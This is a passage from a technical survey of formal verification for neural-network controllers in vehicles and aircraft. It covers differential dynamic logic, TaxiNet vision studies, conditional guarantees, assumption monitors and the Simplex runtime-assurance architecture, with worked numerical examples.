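Real vehicles move continuously, so their contracts usually come from harder mathematics. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems in which a program and physical motion alternate. A typical statement has the form

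start → [(control; motion)*] safe

In words, if the system starts in a permitted state, it is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion. Differential equations describe the motion. To prove the statement, engineers look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true in every round and implies safety.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts with such a proof for a control envelope, which lists all the actions permitted in each state instead of choosing one. In the paper's cruise-control example, the car ahead drives at constant speed, and the car behind may always brake fully but may take any other action only under certain conditions.

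A simplified version shows where these conditions come from. Let g be the gap, v the speed at which it closes, b the full braking and T the control period. The invariant is g > v²/(2b), because full braking then prevents a collision. The envelope permits an acceleration a if the invariant will still be true after one period:

g − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2b)

With v = 20 m/s, b = 8 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, holding the speed requires a gap of more than 27 m, and accelerating at 2 m/s² requires more than about 27.5 m. With a gap of 27.2 m, the car may therefore hold its speed but not accelerate at that rate.

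The envelope becomes the network's contract, which requires the network to choose a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that any network meeting this contract keeps the system safe for all time.

The condition contains squared speeds, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues first replace the squared terms with linear bounds and run an ordinary verifier. If it reports possible counterexamples, they check these against the exact condition. This is feasible because a ReLU network is linear within each small region of inputs, so the exact check can leave out the network's units.

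Teuber and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 units, which are larger than those in the ARCH competition. They took the contract from a collision-avoidance envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. They considered intruders in level flight and left out "clear of conflict" advice. Of the eight networks, one for each previous piece of advice, only those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" met the contract. Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six networks each had between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions of counterexamples. In one encounter, the network advises a descent after previously advising a climb, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. If the intruder is climbing or descending, even the two successful networks have counterexamples.

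### Joining the two proofs

A contract is useful only if the proof about the system and the proof about the network use the same one. Teuber and colleagues proved the system half in a program for differential dynamic logic and the network half in their own verifier, then joined the results with a proof on paper. A mistake in translating the contract from one program to the other could go unnoticed. In one ARCH benchmark, for instance, the control signal is the network's output minus 10. If only one proof included this subtraction, both could be correct and the system could still fail.

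Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, address this with Vehicle, a language in which engineers write the contract once. Vehicle translates the contract into a loss for training the network, questions for a network verifier, and a statement for an interactive theorem prover, a program in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks every step. Daggitt and colleagues connected Vehicle to four such provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra) and proved the crosswind car safe in each. They also report a Rocq proof for a medical device with a neural controller. This proof covers continuous motion over unlimited time.

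The theorem prover receives only the contract and a verifier's report of having proved it, not the network itself, because networks with millions of weights are too large for present theorem provers. Engineers therefore must trust the verifier and Vehicle's translation as well as the theorem prover. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file so that it can detect if someone has replaced the network since the proof.

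### Who supplies the contract

In these examples, people who understood the physics supplied the contract. Boyer and colleagues had studied the crosswind car with a conventional controller before anyone gave it a network, and control engineers have long known when a following car must brake. Tools can derive some envelopes automatically, but they also need equations for the motion and a precise definition of safety. Nobody has such a contract for driving through a city. The contracts above also assume that quantities such as distance and speed are known, but a car may have to estimate them from camera images.

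The contract must be strong enough to make the system safe and weak enough for a useful network to meet it. If the crosswind contract allowed a deviation of 2 instead of 1.25, the algebra would guarantee only that the next position is within 3.75 units of the centre. The next reading could then be as large as 4, where the contract no longer applies, so the proof would fail at the following step. If the contract allowed no deviation, a trained network would almost certainly fail to meet it. A network that fails its contract may still be safe, because the contract may forbid harmless actions. For VerticalCAS, Teuber and colleagues showed that some failures are dangerous by giving encounters in which following the network's advice leads to a near collision.

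They say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time. One of their other examples was an airship controller that performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input range, because certain unlikely gusts of wind could make it fail.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, blocking the action that leads to the unsafe state is often too late. If a car is 20 m from an obstacle and needs 25 m to stop, no action will prevent a collision. The mistake happened earlier, when the car could still have stopped. Retraining can correct earlier actions, but it changes the whole network and may introduce new failures.

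Kresse and colleagues use the failed proof to find the earlier mistake. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and apply one fixed action in each:

1. It runs the reachability analysis until some set of states leads to an unsafe state.
2. It tries other actions in the cells concerned.
3. If no action helps, it goes back one control period and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for one period longer. It repeats this until it finds one or reaches the start.
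4. It combines the corrections. Two failures may demand different actions in the same cell, and the method then has to look for another solution, if necessary further back.
5. It changes only the affected cells and resumes the analysis from the earliest point that the changes affect.

On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers in about 19 seconds each, without information about which states were unrecoverable, meaning that a collision could no longer be avoided. The repaired controllers are provably safe for all time when started from about 96% of the states in which the car is closing in on the car ahead but can still avoid a collision. With full information about the unrecoverable states, repair took about 2 seconds and changed roughly 8% of the controller's behaviour. Retraining similar controllers on the counterexamples until they passed took 25 seconds and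 changed 97% of their behaviour. Another retraining method, which had no information about the unrecoverable states, produced no controller that was safe in all test runs.

Kresse and colleagues also repaired a controller that steers a car around an obstacle. It had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells, and the controller then passed. Simulated runs almost never reach some of these cells, so the original controller may have had a rare fault there. Alternatively, the computed reachable sets may have been too large, in which case the repair removed a false alarm and made the controller no safer.

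The method has so far worked only on tasks with few dimensions, and it uses unusual controllers built from Boolean lookup tables. An ordinary ReLU network has no cells with fixed actions, so engineers cannot correct it one cell at a time. They could add a second network that corrects its output in the failing regions. Kresse and colleagues tried this for cruise control but could not verify the combined network because their verifier did not support it.

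## Proofs about systems that see through a camera

The closed-loop proofs described so far assume the controller receives the true distance and speed, or readings with a small known error. A car or aircraft that steers by camera receives an image instead. To calculate where such a system can go next, engineers need a model of how the state of the world determines the image, and nobody has an exact one.

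Geometry partly determines what a camera records. The usual camera model calculates an object's width in pixels by multiplying its real width by a constant of the lens and dividing by its distance. With a constant of 1,000, a car 1.8 m wide spans 72 pixels at 25 m and 36 pixels at 50 m. But the brightness of those pixels also depends on the sun, the clouds, the car's paint and any dirt on the lens. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods that researchers have tried. Some use geometric models of the scene and the camera, but these treat the environment as deterministic, so the same position always produces the same image.

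Most of the other methods replace the camera, and often the network that reads its images, with something simpler. Several teams have done this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway or runway. A camera on the wing takes a picture, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's offset from the centreline in metres and its heading in degrees. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command. The studies used different versions of the network and set different limits, so their failure rates are not directly comparable.

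### A flight simulator

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used the flight simulator X-Plane to produce the images. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because many test runs started further away than that, Fremont and colleagues usually checked a weaker requirement. If c is the offset in metres, it reads

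F≤10 s G (|c| ≤ 1.5)

Within 10 seconds, the aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centreline and then stay there until the run ends. The tests went as follows:

1. A short program describes the conditions: any time from 6 am to 6 pm, six types of cloud, rain or none, and a start up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.
2. For each set of conditions drawn from this program, X-Plane renders the images and simulates the aircraft for 30 seconds while TaxiNet steers.
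3. The testing toolkit VerifAI records how far each run was from violating the requirement.
4. The researchers plot these results against each condition and test suspected causes separately.

The aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. It did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. On clear afternoons its performance was erratic, and Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the image after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. When they gave the controller the true offset and heading instead of the network's estimates, every failing case passed, so the network's errors had caused the failures.

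Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on the same number of new images, drawn from the same program. The aircraft now met the requirement in 82% of runs and left the runway in 3.9%. With extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway, the figures were 86% and 0.5%, but the aircraft performed worse elsewhere on the runway than with the other retrained networks. More data on a known failure did not always help. When they added images of the crossing to an existing training set and continued training, the success rate fell from 82% to 73%. They call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is only a prototype.

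These results come from testing rather than proof, and the percentages apply only to X-Plane under the chosen conditions, which did not include snow, for example. The failures are useful even if the simulator is imperfect, because engineers can check on a real runway whether a shadow or a crossing causes the same trouble. The successes are harder to apply to a real aircraft, because they depend on how closely X-Plane's images match the real camera's.

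### A generative network

A simulator is far too complicated for a network verifier to analyse. Sydney Katz and colleagues (2022; not the Katz of Reluplex) therefore trained a generative network to imitate its images, in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* describes their method, which has four main steps:

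1. They reduced X-Plane images to 8 by 16 grey pixels and trained a generator to produce such an image from the aircraft's offset and heading. Two further inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8, account for differences between images taken in the same state.
2. They trained a smaller network, with 232,000 parameters instead of 2.76 million, to copy the generator.
3. They fed its images into a small version of TaxiNet. The result is one network that goes from the true state to the estimated state.
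4. They divided the starting states into 128 × 128 cells and analysed the closed loop with standard network verifiers.

The combined network takes four inputs instead of 128 pixel values, so a verifier can split the ranges of those inputs and no longer has to check images that are only noise.

As in the competition benchmark with generated images, the proof relies on an assumption about the generator in place of a model of the camera. That assumption is hard to check because the two extra inputs have no physical meaning. Nobody can tell whether the range from −0.8 to 0.8 includes the shadow at 3 pm or a wet runway. If it does not, the proof does not cover those conditions.

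### A table of measured errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, leave out the images altogether. They replace the camera and the network with a table of how often the network gives each answer:

1. They divide the offset, up to 8 m either way, into five bands 3.2 m wide. They divide the heading, up to 35 degrees either way, into three bands: left, straight and right.
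2. They run TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and count, for each true band, how often the network reports each band.
3. They turn the counts into probabilities.
4. They combine these with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance.
5. A program called PRISM computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway (an offset above 8 m) or turns more than 35 degrees.

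A small part of the table is enough to follow the calculation by hand:

| True state | Network reports left | Network reports centred or straight | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position: centred | 1.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% |
| Position: one band to the right | 0.1% | 33.9% | 66.0% |
| Heading: straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Heading: right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Suppose the aircraft is centred and heading straight, so it should go straight on. The controller turns right if the network reports "centred, heading left", or if it reports a position left of the centreline and a heading that is straight or left. The probability of a right turn is therefore

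0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) ≈ 0.266

This turn takes the aircraft one band to the right, heading right. It should now turn left. If the controller turns right again, the heading exceeds 35 degrees. The same reports cause this mistake, but with the probabilities for the new state:

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) ≈ 0.037

The probability of both mistakes is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The corresponding path to the left adds less than 0.001%, because the network is much better at recognising a left heading. The aircraft can also leave the taxiway in three moves. After the first mistaken turn, it goes straight on into the outermost band with probability 0.199, then straight on again and off the taxiway with probability 0.172. The probability of this sequence is about 0.9%.

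PRISM does the same for longer runs and takes less than 0.1 seconds for a 30-step horizon. The size of the calculation depends on the number of bands, not on the network, so the method would work equally well for a network with billions of parameters.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a guard that uses rules about the network's internal values to reject images the network is likely to get wrong. On the 82.1% of images that passed, the network got the heading right 76% of the time, up from 70%, and both failure probabilities fell. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. Successive images are not independent, so if one fails, the next probably will too. Ten failures in a row are therefore probably more likely than they would be if each image failed independently, when the probability would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million.

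The same problem affects the whole model, which draws each step's error independently of the last. If a shadow makes the network misread the heading, the network may repeat the error for as long as the shadow is there. Păsăreanu and colleagues also state that the images must be independent samples that represent real use, and that their distribution must not change over time. These same conditions make held-out accuracy hard to use as evidence, and they apply to every row of the table.

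The counts are also uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but within two hours they could compute them only for a horizon of four steps. In their code this allows three moves, the fewest in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway. They also ignored mistakes that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never reported "right" for the 2,101 images with a left heading, but by the 3/n bound, the probability of that mistake could still be as high as 0.14%.

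### The same table in bright and dark images

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a table for each. The network got the heading right in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. For two true states, the counts of the most important answers are:

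| True state | Light | Correct report | Report "centred, heading left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| centred, straight | bright | 964 | 44 |
| centred, straight | dark | 499 | 621 |
| left of centre, straight | bright | 475 | 39 |
| left of centre, straight | dark | 125 | 765 |

When the aircraft is centred and heading straight, the network's most frequent answer is correct in bright images and wrong in dark ones. Given the wrong answer, the controller from the worked example turns the aircraft right, off the centreline. When the aircraft is left of the centre, the same wrong answer is far more common but does no harm, because the aircraft should turn right anyway. Unlike accuracy alone, the closed-loop calculation distinguishes between these two errors.

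Watson and colleagues computed the probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps each. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and the calculation assumes the worst starting state for the rest:

| Light in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
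| one table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table gives a figure ten times too high for bright conditions and just over half the correct figure for dark ones. It would be right only if the lighting were drawn at random again at each step, in the same proportions as in the dataset.

Watson and colleagues summarise each period by a vector b and a matrix A to avoid repeating the whole calculation for every sequence. For each starting state, b gives the probability of failure during the period, and A gives the probability of ending in each non-failure state. The failure probabilities over two consecutive periods are then b₁ + A₁b₂. Computing the TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds, and the failure probabilities for any sequence of bright and dark periods can then be calculated almost instantly.

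They can also bound the risk of failure when nobody knows the order of bright and dark periods in advance. They look for a condition on the probabilities of the aircraft's possible states that stays true after every period and limits the probability of failure in the next period to ε. The probability of failure over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If all the periods are bright, ε can be 1%, and the probability of failure over five periods is at most 4.9%. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, they use an ε of 30.6%, which raises the five-period bound to 84%.

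Two tables describe the conditions better than one, but someone must still decide which conditions need their own table. Fremont and colleagues found that shadows caused failures on clear afternoons, when the images are bright, so "bright" may still be too broad a category. Light also changes gradually rather than in two steps. Watson and colleagues advise against taking their probabilities at face value because the aircraft models are so coarse.

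### The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe

It is also possible to start from the other end and ask what the network would have to do for the aircraft to be safe. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive such a condition without analysing the network or looking at any images. They call it the weakest assumption because it rules out nothing that is safe, given the information it refers to. The derivation has five steps:

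1. They model the controller and the aircraft with a finite number of states, here three positions and three headings, and check that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is correct.
2. They then allow the network to report anything at any time, and mark the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
3. They work backwards and also mark any state from which the aircraft's next move leads to a marked one, whatever the network reports.
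4. The system in use sees only the estimates, so they merge states that the same sequence of estimates can lead to. If one of the merged states is marked, they mark the whole group.
5. They remove the marked states. The sequences of estimates that remain are the assumption.

For example, the aircraft starts centred and straight, and a wrong estimate causes a right turn. The aircraft is now on the right and heading right, so only a left turn keeps it safe. The assumption permits only the three estimates that make the controller turn left: "right, straight", "right, heading right" and "centred, heading right". Two of these are wrong but harmless. Păsăreanu and colleagues extract such rules as requirements for the network, and their industry partner has begun to use them.

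The model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, but the assumption has only seven. With 101 positions instead of three, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

An assumption this small can serve as a runtime monitor that stops the aircraft as soon as the network outputs something the assumption does not permit. PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft with this monitor never violates either safety limit. The result holds for any network, camera or lighting, so the proof needs no model of how images form.

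The monitor can instead use the commands to determine where the aircraft is, because in this model each command moves the aircraft in exactly one way from a known starting position. The seven states of the assumption are the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface could move the aircraft into another band, and the monitor would then permit the wrong estimates. The aircraft would have little need for the camera if engineers could rely on the commands to give its position over a long distance.

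The network's errors still matter because they determine how often the monitor stops the aircraft. With the error rates in the published code, the chance of a stop within the first two steps is about 8%. Over longer runs, that chance approaches 100%, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

Other researchers write the condition as a perception contract, which relates the true state to the estimate, for instance by limiting the difference between them. Mitra and colleagues describe a study of automatic landing that starts with a wide range of lighting and sun angles. If no contract both fits the data and keeps the aircraft safe, the researchers narrow the range and try again. The result is a set of conditions in which the system should be safe, but this conclusion depends on the data used to fit the contract. Like the 1 m limit on the braking car's distance error, a perception contract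 refers to the true state, so a network verifier cannot prove it.

### Emergency braking with a learned world model

*Stochastic World Models* also uses generated images, but gives the extra inputs a physical meaning. A world model is a network that learns to produce what a sensor would observe. In the main test, a car must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. One network uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another uses this estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times a second. The car slows at 2.53 m/s² even without braking, and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking.

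The researchers recorded 240 runs in the driving simulator CARLA, which gave about 13,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The sun's height above the horizon varied from run to run. They trained the world model to reproduce each image from the car's state and the sun's height. The model has about 29,000 parameters, and training takes half a minute.

They set aside 50 complete runs with 2,487 images to measure its fidelity, and used two scores. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. The generative networks in this comparison come from an earlier study by Cai and colleagues (2025).

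| Images | Model | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, grey | generative network | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | generative network | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The colour comparison somewhat favours the world model because it received the true height of the sun for each image, while the generative network's extra inputs stayed at the middle of their range. On TaxiNet's simpler scenes, the largest world model had an RMSE of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the generators. The researchers measured only fidelity on these scenes and did not repeat the proofs.

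For braking, they divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells and treated each cell as follows:

1. They simulate 5,000 random combinations of starting state and extra inputs. If the car hits the obstacle in any of them, they count the whole cell as unsafe.
2. Otherwise, a verifier bounds the possible images, distance estimates, brake commands and motion, step by step, and splits the cell if the bounds are too loose.
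3. If this fails, they try to bound several steps at once.
4. If that also fails, they work backwards from a collision and check whether any state the car can reach leads to it.

| Images and model | Verifier | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, generative network | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, generative network | new procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
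| Colour, world model | new procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe because of physical limits on braking, not mistakes by the networks. At full braking the stopping distance is v²/(2 × 7.93), which averages 18.9 m over speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, so no controller could stop in time in about 32% of the range.

The verification takes a lot of computing time for such a small system. A thousand GPU-hours is about six weeks on one processor, and nearly all of it went on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left open. The researchers estimate that the colour version would take about 3,600 hours to finish. They also had to replace the original distance network with a simpler one, because the original uses attention, the mechanism in transformers, which verifiers handle poorly. In a test with a limit of ten GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler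 network and ten with an attention network of the original size. But the simpler network was less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 m on held-out images, compared with 0.17 m for the attention network.

The colour proofs cover every height of the sun from 0 to 90 degrees, even if the height changes at every step, which is more than a real car would need. Engineers can check this condition, unlike the range from −0.8 to 0.8. But rain, fog and other kinds of obstacle are not inputs to the model, and all the images come from one simulated town. The researchers also do not claim that their bounds account for every rounding error.

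Even within those conditions, the generated images differ from the simulator's by an RMSE of 0.118, or about 30 of the usual 256 brightness levels. A proof that the distance estimate is robust to changes of that size might cover the difference, but the local robustness proofs for small photographs described earlier covered changes of at most eight levels.

A limit on how much the distance estimates can differ between real and generated images would be more useful than a limit on how much the pixels can differ, because the pixels affect the brakes only through the estimates. If engineers knew that the two estimates for the same state never differ by more than, say, 0.5 m, they could add that margin to the proof. The study plots the median and the middle half of the estimates for each distance, which shows how the network usually responds but not the largest possible difference.

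## Guarantees that hold only if their assumptions hold

The proofs about the braking car concern equations. Each proof gives a conditional guarantee, a proved statement that applies to the real system only if its listed assumptions hold.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, define this relationship using four things:

- w, the real system
- e, the environment in which it operates
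- m, the model that engineers analyse
- x, the material they use at design time, such as training data or a trained network

The proof establishes a property Ĝ of m and x, but engineers want a property G of w and e. An assumption A is a statement about all four, and the guarantee has the form

(Ĝ is true of m and x) and (A is true of w, e, m and x) ⇒ G is true of w and e

For the braking car, m is the set of equations with 8 m/s² of braking, 0.2 seconds of delay and a sensor error of at most 1 m. Ĝ is the property that the modelled car stops short of the obstacle, and G is the same property of the real car. Under A, the real road, brakes and sensor are at least as good as these figures, and the obstacle stands still. Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if it could turn out to be false, which excludes "the environment behaves reasonably".

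If A is false, the proof does not apply, but G may still be true. Suppose a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s². A car travelling at 5 m/s starts braking when it measures the obstacle 6.6 m away. Sensor error and delays use up at most 2 m, and the car needs 3.1 m to stop, so it stops in time. At 20 m/s on the same road, it hits the obstacle.

A statistical estimate, such as the 3/n bound, reflects whatever happened in the road tests, including the effects of causes that nobody modelled, but it allows some failures and depends on how engineers chose the tests. The braking proof rules out failure in every one of infinitely many states, but covers only what is in the model. Engineers cannot use either method to establish the unconditional claim that this car never hits a stationary obstacle.

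Some guarantees combine proof and statistics. Li and colleagues recommend stating them as

Pr over data collection [ Pr over runs [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, if engineers repeated the procedure many times with fresh data, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce a system for which the guarantee holds on 99.9% of runs. This still assumes that runs in deployment come from the distribution that the engineers analysed.

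### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on systems in which software controls physical equipment. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about assurance during operation. They marked every guarantee and every condition attached to it, looking for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume", and found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, which they revised until new papers required no further changes. Two people labelled a sample of 10–20% to check consistency.

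About half of the tags concerned the model: 35.5% its mathematical form and 14.3% how well it matches the real system. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Assumptions about neural networks were rare, and the two tags for them each made up less than 6%. Most papers whose guarantees involved a network treated it as an ordinary mathematical function, for example a smooth one, and did not state what they required of it. If such a guarantee fails in practice, engineers cannot easily tell whether the network caused the failure. Safety guarantees also relied on assumptions about perception less often than performance guarantees did.

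Li and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have counted some assumptions about sensors and networks under the broad tag for a model's mathematical form. They also acknowledge that researchers may leave assumptions out of their papers to save space, so the figures describe what researchers publish, not what engineers check before they deploy a system.

### How engineers can support an assumption

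Engineers can support some assumptions by proof, some by measurement and some by monitoring during operation. For others they have only judgement. The braking car has examples of each:

| Assumption | Support | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding never changes the network's decision | Proof: a bound on the rounding error | The computer does the arithmetic in a different way from the one analysed |
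| The brakes engage fully within 0.15 s | Measurement: tests on a sample of cars | Brakes wear, or the sample is not typical |
| The road allows 8 m/s² of braking | Monitoring: comparing commanded with actual braking | The car may discover ice only when it brakes |
| The list of assumptions is complete | Judgement: hazard analysis and review | Nobody thought of the cause |

Many assumptions need more than one kind of support. To show that a camera network overstates distances by at most 1 m, engineers can measure its errors on labelled images and compare its estimates with radar readings during operation. But they still have to judge whether the labelled images represent real use.

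Monitoring is not always possible. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that some properties depend on future events or on physical states that the system cannot observe, and that others take too long to check while the system is running. Engineers also often have to use test results to set the level at which a monitor raises an alarm. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold chosen this way provides empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

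### Combining the probabilities

Suppose a proof allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour while its assumptions hold, and the probability that an assumption fails in a given hour is 10⁻³. Every system failure happens either while the assumptions hold or while they do not, so

P(failure) ≤ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ = 0.001000001

The evidence therefore supports a failure probability of only about 10⁻³ per hour, which Bloomfield and Rushby associate with weak assurance. A proof that allowed no failures would remove only the final 1.

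The true probability may be lower, because a failed assumption does not always lead to harm. If only 1% of failures did, the bound would be about 10⁻⁵, but engineers would need evidence for the 1%. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues found that when assumptions failed in simulation, a car climbing a hill stayed safe 18% of the time and an underwater vehicle 6% of the time. They had looked for assumptions whose failure usually leads to a violation, so failed assumptions may lead to violations less often in other systems.

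With several assumptions, engineers can add the probabilities. This is the union bound:

P(at least one assumption fails) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + P(A₂ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails)

Suppose that in a million hours of driving, the road is too slippery for 100 hours, the brakes are too slow for 200 and the distance error is too large for 700. If these hours never overlap, at least one assumption fails in 1,000 hours. If they overlap as much as possible, the total is 700 hours. Adding the three numbers counts overlapping hours more than once, so the sum can be too high but never too low. The bound of 10⁻³ therefore holds whether or not the failures are independent. Assuming independence would reduce it only to 0.0009998.

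Independence matters when several things must all fail before harm occurs. Two sensors that each miss an obstacle with probability 10⁻⁴ will both miss it with probability 10⁻⁸ if their failures are independent. Without assuming independence, engineers can claim only that this probability is at most 10⁻⁴, because the sensors may always fail together.

Engineers also have to account for how long each failure lasts. If a sensor slips out of alignment once in 10,000 hours and nobody notices for 100 hours, the assumption about its error is false about 1% of the time. If the car detects the fault within an hour, that falls to about 0.01%.

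### Monitoring the assumptions

Ruchkin and colleagues combine monitors for separate assumptions into a single estimate of whether a proof currently applies:

1. Engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions.
2. They build a monitor for each assumption, which outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. Using recorded runs, they adjust it so that when it outputs 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time.
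3. They combine the outputs, for example by multiplying them.

In the second case study, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 m from it. The guarantee assumes that the vehicle's position and heading lie in the region for which the proof succeeded. One monitor represents the vehicle's possible states as many weighted samples and outputs the share of the weight inside this region. The guarantee also assumes that the vehicle moves as the model predicts, which may not be true if a fin is stuck. A second monitor checks whether the last four observations are consistent with the model.

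If the monitors output 0.9 and 0.8 and the assumptions are independent, the combined confidence is the product, 0.72. Without independence, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least 0.70 by the union bound (1 − (0.1 + 0.2)) and at most 0.80.

The monitors' own errors add to this uncertainty. Ruchkin and colleagues proved limits on the average error of the combined confidence, but only for two assumptions, and the proof requires a form of independence. If neither monitor is ever wrong by more than 0.05, and each output has a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is

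0.2 × 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05² ≈ 0.14

In the experiments, the product of the monitors' outputs predicted safety better than either monitor alone. For a random pair of one safe and one unsafe case, the product was higher for the safe one 82% of the time with the underwater vehicle and 78% with the hill car, compared with 80% and 70% for the better single monitor. But the product differed from the actual frequency of safety by 11 and 13 percentage points on average, and in the worst confidence range it was too optimistic by about 18 points. These errors are far too large to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. For the hill car, adjusting the monitors to be more cautious also made some of the highest confidences less cautious. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning and not as the final judge of safety.

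A monitor can lower the earlier bound if engineers know how often it misses a failure. Suppose an assumption fails with probability 10⁻³ per hour, the monitor misses 1% of these failures, and the car responds safely to the rest. The bound then falls to about 10⁻⁵ per hour. By the 3/n rule, engineers need about 300 failures of the assumption, all of them detected, to support a miss rate of 1%. Waiting for that many failures would take about 300,000 hours, so engineers have to cause them deliberately. As with detectors of unfamiliar inputs, they can test only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

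### A simple controller that takes over

A warning is useful only if something can act on it in time. In runtime assurance, engineers enforce safety while the system is running instead of proving that the learned controller is safe. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller normally operates the system and a decision module switches to a simple, verified backup controller when necessary.

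*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states. If the backup controller takes over in any of these states, it keeps the system within the set from then on, so the system stays safe. The decision module must switch to the backup before the system leaves the set. A common method is to shrink the set by the furthest the system can move between two checks.

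For the braking car, let the backup brake at 8 m/s², and suppose the brakes take 0.15 seconds to engage. The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At each check, the module asks whether the backup could still stop the car if it took over only at the next check. At 20 m/s, the worst case is that the car accelerates for 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 seconds before it brakes:

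- The car covers 20 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25²/2 ≈ 5.1 m and reaches 20.75 m/s.
- It then needs 20.75²/16 ≈ 26.9 m to stop.
- The sensor may overstate the distance by 1 m.

The module therefore switches to the backup when the measured distance is 33 m or less. At 33.5 m, the learned controller keeps running. Even if it accelerates the car as hard as it can, the backup can take over at the next check and stop the car about half a metre from the obstacle.

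The safety proof needs three statements:

- The car starts in a recoverable state.
- From every recoverable state, the backup stops the car in time.
- If the module leaves the learned controller in charge, the car is still in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the controller does.

Together they show that the car is in a recoverable state at every check. None of them depends on the network's weights, so the proof stays valid after retraining. It holds even if the network is sabotaged, provided that the network cannot interfere with the decision module, the backup, the sensor or the brakes. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, uses a similar test that looks two control periods ahead.

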